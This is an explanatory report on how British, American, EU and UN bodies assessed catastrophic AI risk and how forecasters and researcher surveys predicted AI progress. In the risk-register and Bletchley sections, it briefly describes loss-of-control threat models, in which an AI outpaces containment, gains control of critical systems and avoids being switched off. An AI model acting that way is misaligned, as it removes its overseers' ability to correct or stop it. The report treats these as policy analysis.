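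Productivity is another check on the total, since replacing people with machines should raise output per hour. If machines took over 47% of working hours in 20 years and output stayed the same, output per remaining hour would rise by 89%, or about 3.2% a year, from that cause alone. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year from all causes. The White House had reported average productivity growth of 2.5% a year for the decade after 1995 and 1.0% for the decade after 2005. Productivity is growing faster than it was when the White House published those figures, but no faster than it did while the internet was spreading.

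Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so it is too early to say their total was wrong. The order of automation so far, however, is close to the reverse of what they expected. They put truck and taxi drivers in the first wave, but automation reached writing and programming before most driving, with no plateau in between.

Employment has changed much more slowly than the technology, and most experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have kept their jobs. Firms need time to reorganise, and they may find it easier to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss someone who knows the business. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, researchers are still combining exposure scores with employment records to see whether the two are correlated. This method can show which occupations are changing, but not when the change will reach mid-career workers.

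## Risk registers, threat assessments and the politics of catastrophic AI risk

A finance ministry that misjudges how many jobs are at risk has years to correct its plans, but governments also have to prepare for sudden and severe harm. They do this partly through national risk registers and the threat assessments that intelligence chiefs give to legislators. Before ChatGPT, British and American officials mentioned AI in these documents but did not warn that it might cause a catastrophe. Such warnings appeared in other official publications, often under the names of outside authors.

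### How a register scores a risk

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. For HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), officials asked experts inside and outside government which events could plausibly happen within two years and do serious harm. The owner of each risk, usually a department, wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version of the event that is still plausible. A scenario for coastal flooding, for example, might specify how high the sea rises and how many towns it reaches.

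The owner then estimated the chance of that scenario. For accidents and natural hazards, departments used data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weighed the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets. Officials also scored the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of impact, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combined the scores into one number.

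HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives the scales. Likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
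| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The highest score for deaths covers everything from a bad industrial disaster to human extinction. An event with a 10% chance of killing 1,500 people and one with a 0.1% chance of killing five million would both score 5 for deaths, but the first would score 4 for likelihood and the second 1, so the first would look more serious. Multiplying chance by deaths reverses the ranking, with 150 expected deaths from the first and 5,000 from the second. Capped scales understate high-impact risks in this way, as Hilton argued in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry.

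The system had already failed on a more familiar danger, a pandemic. Officials had ranked it among the highest-priority risks but planned for influenza. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the inquiry, told the House of Lords (2023) that officials had expected a coronavirus pandemic to cause up to 100 deaths. By then about 211,000 people had died. Coronaviruses had caused two serious outbreaks abroad since 2002, so officials had much more evidence about them than about advanced AI.

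### Why loss of control did not qualify

None of the 38 risks on the matrix in the 2020 register, published the year GPT-3 was released, involves AI. The register mentions AI only in a passage on long-term trends, where HM Government expected AI and quantum technologies to change how the economy functions and how people work. Officials did not estimate the likelihood or impact of any trend, but said the public should "remain aware".

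Loss of control over an AI system could have entered the matrix only if a department had taken responsibility for the risk, described how it might happen and estimated its probability as a percentage. Nobody had seen such an event, so there were no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Experts disagreed about whether it was possible, and official panels had told ministers that the kind of AI it would require was decades away.

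Low probability alone would not have kept catastrophic AI risk out of the register. In 2023 officials included civil nuclear accidents with the highest impact score, though they rated them less likely than a pandemic. But engineers can describe step by step how a reactor might fail, and past accidents help them estimate the odds, while nobody could do either for an AI system escaping human control.

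The short assessment period also made catastrophic AI risk look smaller. If officials in 2020 had thought there was a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, spread evenly over the 30 years, the chance would have been about 0.3% within two years and 0.8% within five. If they had thought that nearly all the danger would come after 2040, both figures would have been close to zero. Because the period moves forward with each edition, the risk would have entered the register only when it was a few years away, leaving little time to negotiate an international agreement.

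The register's defenders can reply that it was never meant to assess speculative risks. Local emergency planners use it to decide how many shelters, pumps and hospital beds they may need, and a fire service can do nothing about the training of a language model. HM Government also plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, so a plan for a blackout is useful whatever caused it. These are good reasons to leave speculative risks out of an emergency handbook but weaker reasons not to assess them elsewhere, and in 2020 the government had published no comparable assessment of AI.

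Officials could also have written AI scenarios that did not depend on human-level machines. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, later noted that AI could make accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation worse. Cyberattacks and disinformation were already in the 2020 register, so the officials responsible for those risks could have added scenarios in which the attacker used AI.

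### AI in the American threat assessments

James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, gave AI a prominent place in his February 2016 threat assessment, eight months before the White House report on AI. The text is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2017). The assessment listed AI second under cyber and technology, which came before terrorism and nuclear weapons, although Clapper cautioned that the order did not necessarily reflect importance.

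Clapper distinguished narrow AI from General AI, which he called "perhaps still decades away". He expected wider use of AI to make systems more vulnerable to cyberattack, help foreign states build weapons, cause accidents and put people out of work. He also warned that enemies could deceive automated systems with false data, and noted that bad data and unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms had already caused large swings in the stock market.

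His successor, Daniel Coats, kept AI in the assessments. In one edition, the intelligence community predicted that emerging technologies would disrupt labour markets and help adversaries build better weapons while regulation lagged behind, according to Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community*. In January 2019, the month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Coats warned that a global race would probably speed up the development of "highly capable, application-specific AI systems", according to NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019).

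Coats was right about the race with China, which became a central concern of American AI policy and remained one under presidents of both parties. But "application-specific" was the wrong description of the technology that mattered most in that race, for the same reason that the advisory panels' categories failed.

Intelligence agencies look for hostile states, terrorists and criminals, so their assessments mostly describe what an enemy might do with AI. A company that loses control of its own model has no hostile intent, and it may be American. The British register had a similar gap, because officials scored attacks by the attacker's intent and accidents by past data. An AI system that pursued a harmful goal of its own would have been hard to score by either method.

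### A chapter on extinction

In 2014 GO-Science published a chapter on how humanity might become extinct, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, by two Oxford researchers (Beckstead and Ord, 2014). It appeared in a volume of evidence by outside contributors, published separately from the main report, *Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014). Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had chosen innovation and risk as the subject of his first annual report. A notice at the front of the evidence volume says that its contents do not represent the policy of any government.

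The chapter treats humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries as evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping humans out in each century, the probability of lasting that long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the true natural risk is probably lower. No similar calculation can offer reassurance about powerful new technologies, because people have lived with them for such a short time. Nuclear weapons were less than 70 years old in 2014, and President Kennedy had put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

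Beckstead and Ord reported that researchers disagreed about the danger from AI. Some thought a disastrous outcome was reasonably possible, while a panel of leading scientists had been sceptical in 2009 about large-scale loss of control. Beckstead and Ord did not claim to know who was right, but concluded that nobody could rule out the danger and that governments should include long-term risks from AI in their horizon scanning.

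This was a modest request, and GO-Science was well placed to act on it. Six years later, AI appeared in the national register only as a trend affecting work. Private discussions may have followed the chapter, but there is no clear public evidence that it changed how officials assessed risk before 2021. The chapter identified the danger well and gave no date for it, which was sensible given the evidence. GO-Science deserves credit for publishing the chapter, but the forecast was Beckstead and Ord's.

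### The European Parliament asks whether to fear AI

In March 2018, the European Parliamentary Research Service published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a debate consisting of four opinion pieces by outside authors. According to Boucher (2018), in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, the pieces grew out of a workshop in October 2017, and the authors were free to argue on their own terms.

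*Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) describes speakers who disagreed about almost everything. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, said AI would never have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity. Olle Häggström, a statistician, thought great harm might be unlikely but would be serious enough to demand attention. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, wanted to shape AI's development to limit the problems. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, proposed international cooperation and a global code of ethics.

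All four pieces reported that serious people feared a catastrophe, but none said what the Parliament's own staff thought about it. The following year, Boucher gave his own view in a briefing for members, *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019). He saw an "immense gap" between runaway AI and existing systems, but added that some possible effects were so serious that even a very small chance of them deserved some reflection. He also observed that the technology companies that dismissed gloomy scenarios often put forward equally unsupported cheerful ones.

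The briefing carried the usual notice that it was not the Parliament's official position. The debate in Brussels had no visible effect on the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which came two years later and had no rules for the kind of system Häggström worried about.

### Three statements in 2021

The clearest official statement before ChatGPT was in HM Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan, published on 22 September, to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Near the end, ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning an AGI whose goals conflict with people's. Because the strategy was government policy, it carries far more weight as an official forecast than the 2014 chapter or the Brussels opinion pieces.

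Ministers also promised that the Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety, and that the government would monitor progress more precisely and quickly. Officials would work with the security agencies to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue. However, AI risk, safety and long-term development take up only about two of the strategy's more than sixty pages, according to its contents list. The strategy ranked the danger well below economic growth and gave no date for it.

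In the same month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report that member states had requested. It set out his own proposals and did not bind them. Guterres wanted a greater effort to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and proposed a regular UN report on global risks. He discussed AI mainly under digital cooperation, where he wanted regulation to keep it in line with shared values, and did not make it a leading example of existential risk.

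The UN report led to more action than most foresight documents did. Member states adopted a Pact for the Future and a Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August 2025. By then ChatGPT had made diplomats widely attentive to AI, so Guterres's report better explains the route these proposals took than why governments were interested in them.

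A House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The committee had unusually good access to people who worried about advanced AI. Its members included the astronomer Lord Rees, founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Lord Browne, an affiliate of the centre. Researchers from the centre gave oral and written evidence, including on technological risk. In a separate submission on the government's resilience strategy, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, the centre warned that human-level AI could be globally catastrophic if its objectives did not match human values.

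The committee's main conclusion, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, was that the government should rely less on forecasting separate disasters and more on making the whole country resilient. This is good advice for floods, blackouts and many unknown dangers, since spare hospital beds are useful in most emergencies. It is less useful for loss of control over AI, which governments may have to prevent because they could not recover from it.

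In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, one member told the House of Lords that they had joined the committee hoping it would grapple with existential risks from technologies such as AI (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). In the same debate, Rees (2023) complained that the country was "still in denial" about a range of new threats.

The inquiry did influence the register. HM Government wrote that the inquiry had informed a review of the risk assessment, which extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years. But the same review removed slow-moving "chronic" risks from the matrix and left them to a separate process. Officials classed AI as a chronic risk, so the longer period did not lead them to score it.

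### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Catastrophic AI risk became a political subject within a few months in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak were among those who signed a letter asking AI companies to pause work on more powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, whose director had rated AI's ability at adult arithmetic for the OECD eight months earlier, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both signed it. Politicians still refer to the statement, and a peer quoted it in the House of Lords debate *AI Systems* (2026).

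| Date | Political event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign the extinction statement |
| August 2023 | Britain's risk register describes AI as a risk, outside the scored matrix |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish safety plans |
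| January 2025 | President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI |
| February 2025 | Britain and the United States decline to sign the Paris summit's declaration; Britain drops "Safety" from its institute's name in favour of "Security" |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| November 2026 | Britain's prime minister calls for nations to agree that people must keep control of AI |

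Britain's risk register lagged behind its diplomacy on AI. In the 2023 edition, HM Government promised to host the first global summit on AI safety but did not score the risk from AI. Its examples of possible harms were an increase in misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, both far less severe than extinction. That August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) also found that Britain's preparations had not kept up with its ambition to lead on AI risk, and judged the country "inadequately resilient".

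In October, GO-Science supplied some of the missing detail in HM Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. According to the paper, AI systems would pose an existential threat only if they outpaced the measures meant to contain them, gained control over critical systems and avoided being switched off. A risk register needs a scenario, and this is the beginning of one. The paper drew on more than 50 experts, whose dates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science also warned that many who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so. Like the 2014 volume, the paper was not a statement of government policy.

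At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China accepted in a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed a shared scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. Neither the declaration nor the report restricts companies, but catastrophic risk had become an ordinary subject for diplomats less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

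British legislators also described the risk in terms of probability. In the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, a peer cited the 2024 inquiry's finding of a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk, though not within three years. The peer found this little comfort to anyone hoping to live longer than that. The term "non-zero" is as vague as "low-probability" in *Global Trends 2040*.

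### Competitiveness, and a return to control

The tone changed in early 2025, when President Trump replaced Biden's order with one aimed at American dominance in AI. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, had promised to regulate the companies building the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill to do so by the end of 2025. Its ministers spoke mainly about growth, data centres and public services. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act.

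Governments stopped putting catastrophic risk first in their speeches, but what they did changed less. Both safety institutes survived under their new names and kept testing models for dangerous abilities, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Concern about AI risk returned to the top of British politics in 2026. In November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. It is too early to know whether other governments will sign, and the shift of 2025 suggests the concern may not last.

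Britain's register has changed more slowly. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to it, according to UK Parliament records. He said that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department keeps its own AI risk register covering national security, the economy and society. A specialised register is probably a better place for such scenarios than a handbook for local planners. They would still be hard to score, because experts have described theoretical routes to loss of control but cannot say how likely they are, as the House of Lords Library notes.

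### Who foresaw the politics?

Predicting that AI will be dangerous is different from predicting that governments will argue about the danger. In 2014, someone could have predicted that advanced AI might kill millions but assumed that politicians would ignore the risk until the deaths occurred. Because governments often meet about things that frighten voters, a person who thought the danger was imaginary could still have correctly predicted a summit.

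Beckstead and Ord came closest to forecasting the politics, although they mostly predicted that political action would be difficult. They thought the technology might develop fast enough to catch "the political world off guard", as it did in 2023. Reducing existential risk benefits everyone, they argued, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. They also noted that the costs of regulation would fall on a few companies, while the benefits would be widely spread and mostly invisible, and that future generations could not vote. Their account fits 2025 well, when companies and governments worried more about losing a race than about a shared danger.

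In the same volume, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University added that commercial rewards would give people strong reasons to develop risky technologies, and that policymakers would have to look for chances to steer that development. Metzinger's call for international cooperation and the 2018 Lords committee's proposal for a global summit were also broadly in line with later events, but they were recommendations, and a person who recommends a summit may think it unlikely. The Lords wanted the summit held in London by the end of 2019, about four years before the one at Bletchley Park.

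Ord (2021) came closest to anticipating Britain's part in the politics of catastrophic AI risk, arguing in a report for policymakers that the country might soon become a global leader in resilience to extreme risks, including AI. Ord was not writing on behalf of the government, and was trying to persuade ministers to take that opportunity.

No official text predicted how events unfolded. A consumer product caused alarm before any disaster had occurred, and the heads of the companies building the technology joined in warning about it. China attended a British summit on the subject, and within fifteen months of the summit the British and American governments had stopped making catastrophe their main theme. Some of this was probably unforeseeable, but officials could have asked what would happen if a sudden advance convinced the public that powerful AI was close, without having to judge whether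 the public would be right.

### Did early attention give Britain its lead?

Before Britain held the first summit and set up one of the first state institutes for testing advanced models, it had produced more official writing on catastrophic AI risk than other governments. That writing may have led to the summit and the institute, but the order of events does not prove it.

The best evidence for this is that the same people stayed involved. Ord wrote for GO-Science in 2014 and for policymakers again in 2021. Shahar Avin, who led the Cambridge centre's written evidence to the Lords inquiry, was Janjeva's co-author in 2023. When ministers suddenly needed advice, they could turn to nearby researchers who had studied the subject for years and knew how Whitehall worked. The 2021 strategy had also made it respectable for civil servants to discuss AGI. GO-Science began consulting experts for its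 frontier AI paper in April 2023, the month before the extinction statement, which suggests officials were not simply reacting to it.

The timing of ministers' decisions suggests the opposite. The 2021 strategy's promises led to no summit or testing institute in the following year. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that left AI mostly to existing regulators and emphasised innovation. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit in June, after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak had a personal interest in technology and wanted an international role for Britain outside the EU. DeepMind was based in London, which gave the government a reason to pay attention regardless of what its advisers had written in 2014.

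Comparison with other governments also weakens the case. The White House set long-term fears about AI aside in 2016, yet the United States announced its own safety institute in the same week as Britain. In 2018 the European Parliament published its debate on whether to fear AI, but it did not lead the diplomacy. A government could therefore build an institute without having paid early official attention to these fears, and early attention was not enough to produce a summit.

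Early attention to catastrophic risk was most plausibly a secondary cause of Britain's response. It let Britain act quickly once a prime minister wanted to, and probably made the summit more concerned with catastrophe than it otherwise would have been. Without ChatGPT and Sunak's interest, the two pages in the National AI Strategy might have had as little effect as the 2014 chapter. The government that renamed the institute in 2025 could draw on the same researchers and strategy, but chose to emphasise growth.

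## Forecasting tournaments and researcher surveys as a comparison

AI researchers and skilled forecasters also made predictions about AI before ChatGPT. Researchers answered surveys about when machines would master particular tasks, and forecasters competed to predict test scores, research spending and world events. Both groups mostly failed to foresee language models, which makes the official misses look less like a fault of government. Like officials, they usually predicted that AI would master code and mathematics later than it did, though some came closer than others, for reasons a government could have learned from.

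### Scoring a probability

A forecasting tournament starts with questions that will have a definite answer by a set date. Each forecaster gives a probability and can usually revise it as news comes in. Once the organisers know the answer, they score each forecaster and often a crowd forecast, such as the median probability.

The most common measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

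(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. It runs from 0, which Metaculus, a public forecasting site, equates with omniscience, to 1, which means complete failure.

In 2022, forecasters in one tournament predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, for a squared error of (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had given it 2.3%, for an error of 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have had an error of 0.25. If AI had failed, the specialists' error would have been 0.007 and the superforecasters' 0.0005.

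The formula rewards people for stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely, and is right about that, can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70%, 0.25 by answering 50%, and 0.30 by answering 100%. A single bad score proves little, because events given a 2% chance should still happen about once in fifty times.

### What the government tournaments asked

Starting in 2011, IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Philip Tetlock, the critic of *Global Trends*, helped lead the winning team, which coined the term "superforecaster". Most questions were about geopolitics and economics, such as whether a ruler would lose power by a certain date. IARPA also paid for SciCast, a prediction market on science and technology, but the market closed in 2015, two years before Google researchers introduced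 the transformer.

The competitions showed that pooling forecasts and briefly training people to avoid common biases both improved accuracy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, attempts to bring these methods into ordinary intelligence work then failed, largely because of internal politics. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed officials and found two more obstacles: decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and many people did not know how accurate the platforms could be. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in June that the National Intelligence Council was going to try crowd forecasting again.

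The best public record of AI questions from before 2023 comes from Foretell, a tournament run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Jason Matheny founded at Georgetown. In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme meant to support American policy decisions. A University of Maryland laboratory with Pentagon funding ran INFER with a grant from Open Philanthropy, according to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

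Seven of the 25 questions on a CSET Foretell list from early 2021 were directly about AI. Foretell had asked five of the seven before, about earlier periods, and already had the answers for those periods.

| Question | Crowd's forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers posted on a leading preprint server, July to September 2020 | 10,793 | 10,808 |
| US job adverts requiring machine-learning skills, July to September 2020 | 37,271 | 39,364 |
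| Share of US news articles on AI that were about privacy and security, summer 2020 | 1.15% | 1.3% |
| Pentagon spending on AI research contracts, July to December 2020 | $441 million | $302.8 million |
| Pentagon spending on AI grants, July to September 2020 | $94.6 million | $41.3 million |

In the months after GPT-3 appeared, Foretell's crowd predicted the number of AI papers to within 15, but its forecast for Pentagon funding was much too high. The other two AI questions were about research with Chinese co-authors and press releases that mentioned ethics. None of the 25 questions on the list was about what an AI system would be able to do, such as whether it would soon write a usable essay. Foretell asked other questions at other times, so the list is only a sample.

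Foretell's method shaped its choice of questions. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) noted that crowds do well on specific events in the near future but struggle with the big questions that matter to policymakers. Foretell therefore began with scenarios, broke each into short-term predictors, and found a measurable quantity for each predictor, as CSET's *Future Indices* describes. The three scenarios were about tension between the United States and China and the fortunes of the AI industry, which led naturally to questions about trade, visas and research budgets. Foretell put numbers on its scenarios, but it left out a sudden advance in what AI can do, the same omission that weakened the intelligence agencies' scenarios.

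Britain's tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) mentions questions on whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date, how far Arctic sea ice would retreat and how fast covid rates would fall. In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and some allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. Cosmic Bazaar was for officials and has no public list of questions, so outsiders can't tell whether any before 2023 were about AI. The first AI questions known to have appeared there were part of a joint project that INFER (2023) announced in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

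### What AI researchers expected

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a Californian research group. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as the point when machines working without human help can do every task better and at lower cost than people.

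Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and published the year in which the average curve reached 50%. It repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results.

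| Survey | 10% chance of machines beating people at every task | 50% chance | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all appeared between the first two surveys, but the central date moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also gave 2060. Machine-learning researchers evidently saw the growth of language models as progress at about the rate they expected. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, the central date moved by thirteen years within a single year. Researchers, who had strong professional reasons to follow language models, therefore changed their view at about the same time as ministers did.

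These dates are less reliable than they look. In 2023, researchers put AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation 69 years apart, although the two are nearly the same achievement. Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. For the 32 specific tasks in both later surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, so the thirteen-year shift came mostly from changed views about the distant goal.

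*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older, more optimistic survey. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be developed by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. An official in 2017 could therefore have cited a respectable survey for any date from 2040 to 2061.

The forecasts for specific tasks were more useful. Levermore (2023) checked 32 from the 2016 survey against what AI could do by February 2023.

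| Task | Even chance by | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | No |
| Earn high marks for a high-school essay | 2023 | No |
| Write good code in the language Python | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2026 | Yes |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | No |
| Win the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | No |
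| Find and prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | No |

By Levermore's count, researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible, and ten were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or two thirds as long (0.29), so the forecasts show no general bias towards late dates. Levermore rounded probabilities down, which made the researchers look more cautious than they were, and had to judge several tasks subjectively.

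Levermore did not think that ChatGPT had met the standard for the essay, but GPT-4 came out the following month, so a date of 2023 was about right. Japan's experts, asked three years later, expected natural-seeming text in 2027. But the American list, like the Japanese one, wrongly put laundry before essays. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

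The 2016 survey also did not describe a general-purpose language model. It listed essays, code and factual questions as separate tasks, then asked about a machine that could beat people at everything. Researchers had no way to say that one program might soon do many of the listed tasks fairly well. AI specialists wrote these questions, yet they left the same gap that weakened the advisory panels' definitions.

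### A mathematics test that jumped in a day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI's scores on four standard tests. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per test by giving probabilities for the best score in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's group had helped create one of the tests, MATH, which consists of school mathematics competition problems that require a written answer. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, and most people would score below 50%.

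Forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by 30 June 2022, and about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI had made nearly as much progress in one year as forecasters expected in four.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
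| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |

The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts closed. If Google had waited until 1 July, the record would probably still have been around 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. Scoring forecasts on a fixed date can therefore exaggerate their error. But the forecasters had put almost no probability on a score near 50%, so the advance would have been just as surprising a day later.

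Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which partly excuses them. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of MATH in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. The June 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group saw only about a one in four chance of a higher score in 2026. Steinhardt suspected that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse. When MATH first came out, at least one person had called the test pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

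### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending the month before ChatGPT's release. The organisers, now at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants gave their forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers, which the institute reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

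| AI result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, specialists had given these four outcomes a 24.6% probability and superforecasters 9.7%. Most participants revised their answers after Minerva, so they had recent proof that AI could improve at mathematics very quickly. At least one forecaster cited Steinhardt's results as a warning "to not underestimate future progress".

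In the same tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in other technologies, so they underestimated AI progress for reasons specific to AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

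The superforecasters' usual methods may have worked against them. In world politics, assuming that things will stay much as they are often works well. It also worked well in the tournament as a whole, where individual participants failed to beat either a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. But assuming little change would have made forecasts less accurate on a test whose record score had just risen from 7% to 50%.

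The most valuable information about AI in 2022 was inside a few companies, and secrecy agreements kept it out of the forecasts. A participant later wrote, in a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), that they had not forecast the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Japan's panels and the National Intelligence Council's consultations also included few people from those companies.

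### The same miss after ChatGPT

Forecasters were still too cautious after ChatGPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies came closest but were mostly a little too optimistic. Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

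The largest errors were again in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on a hard test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

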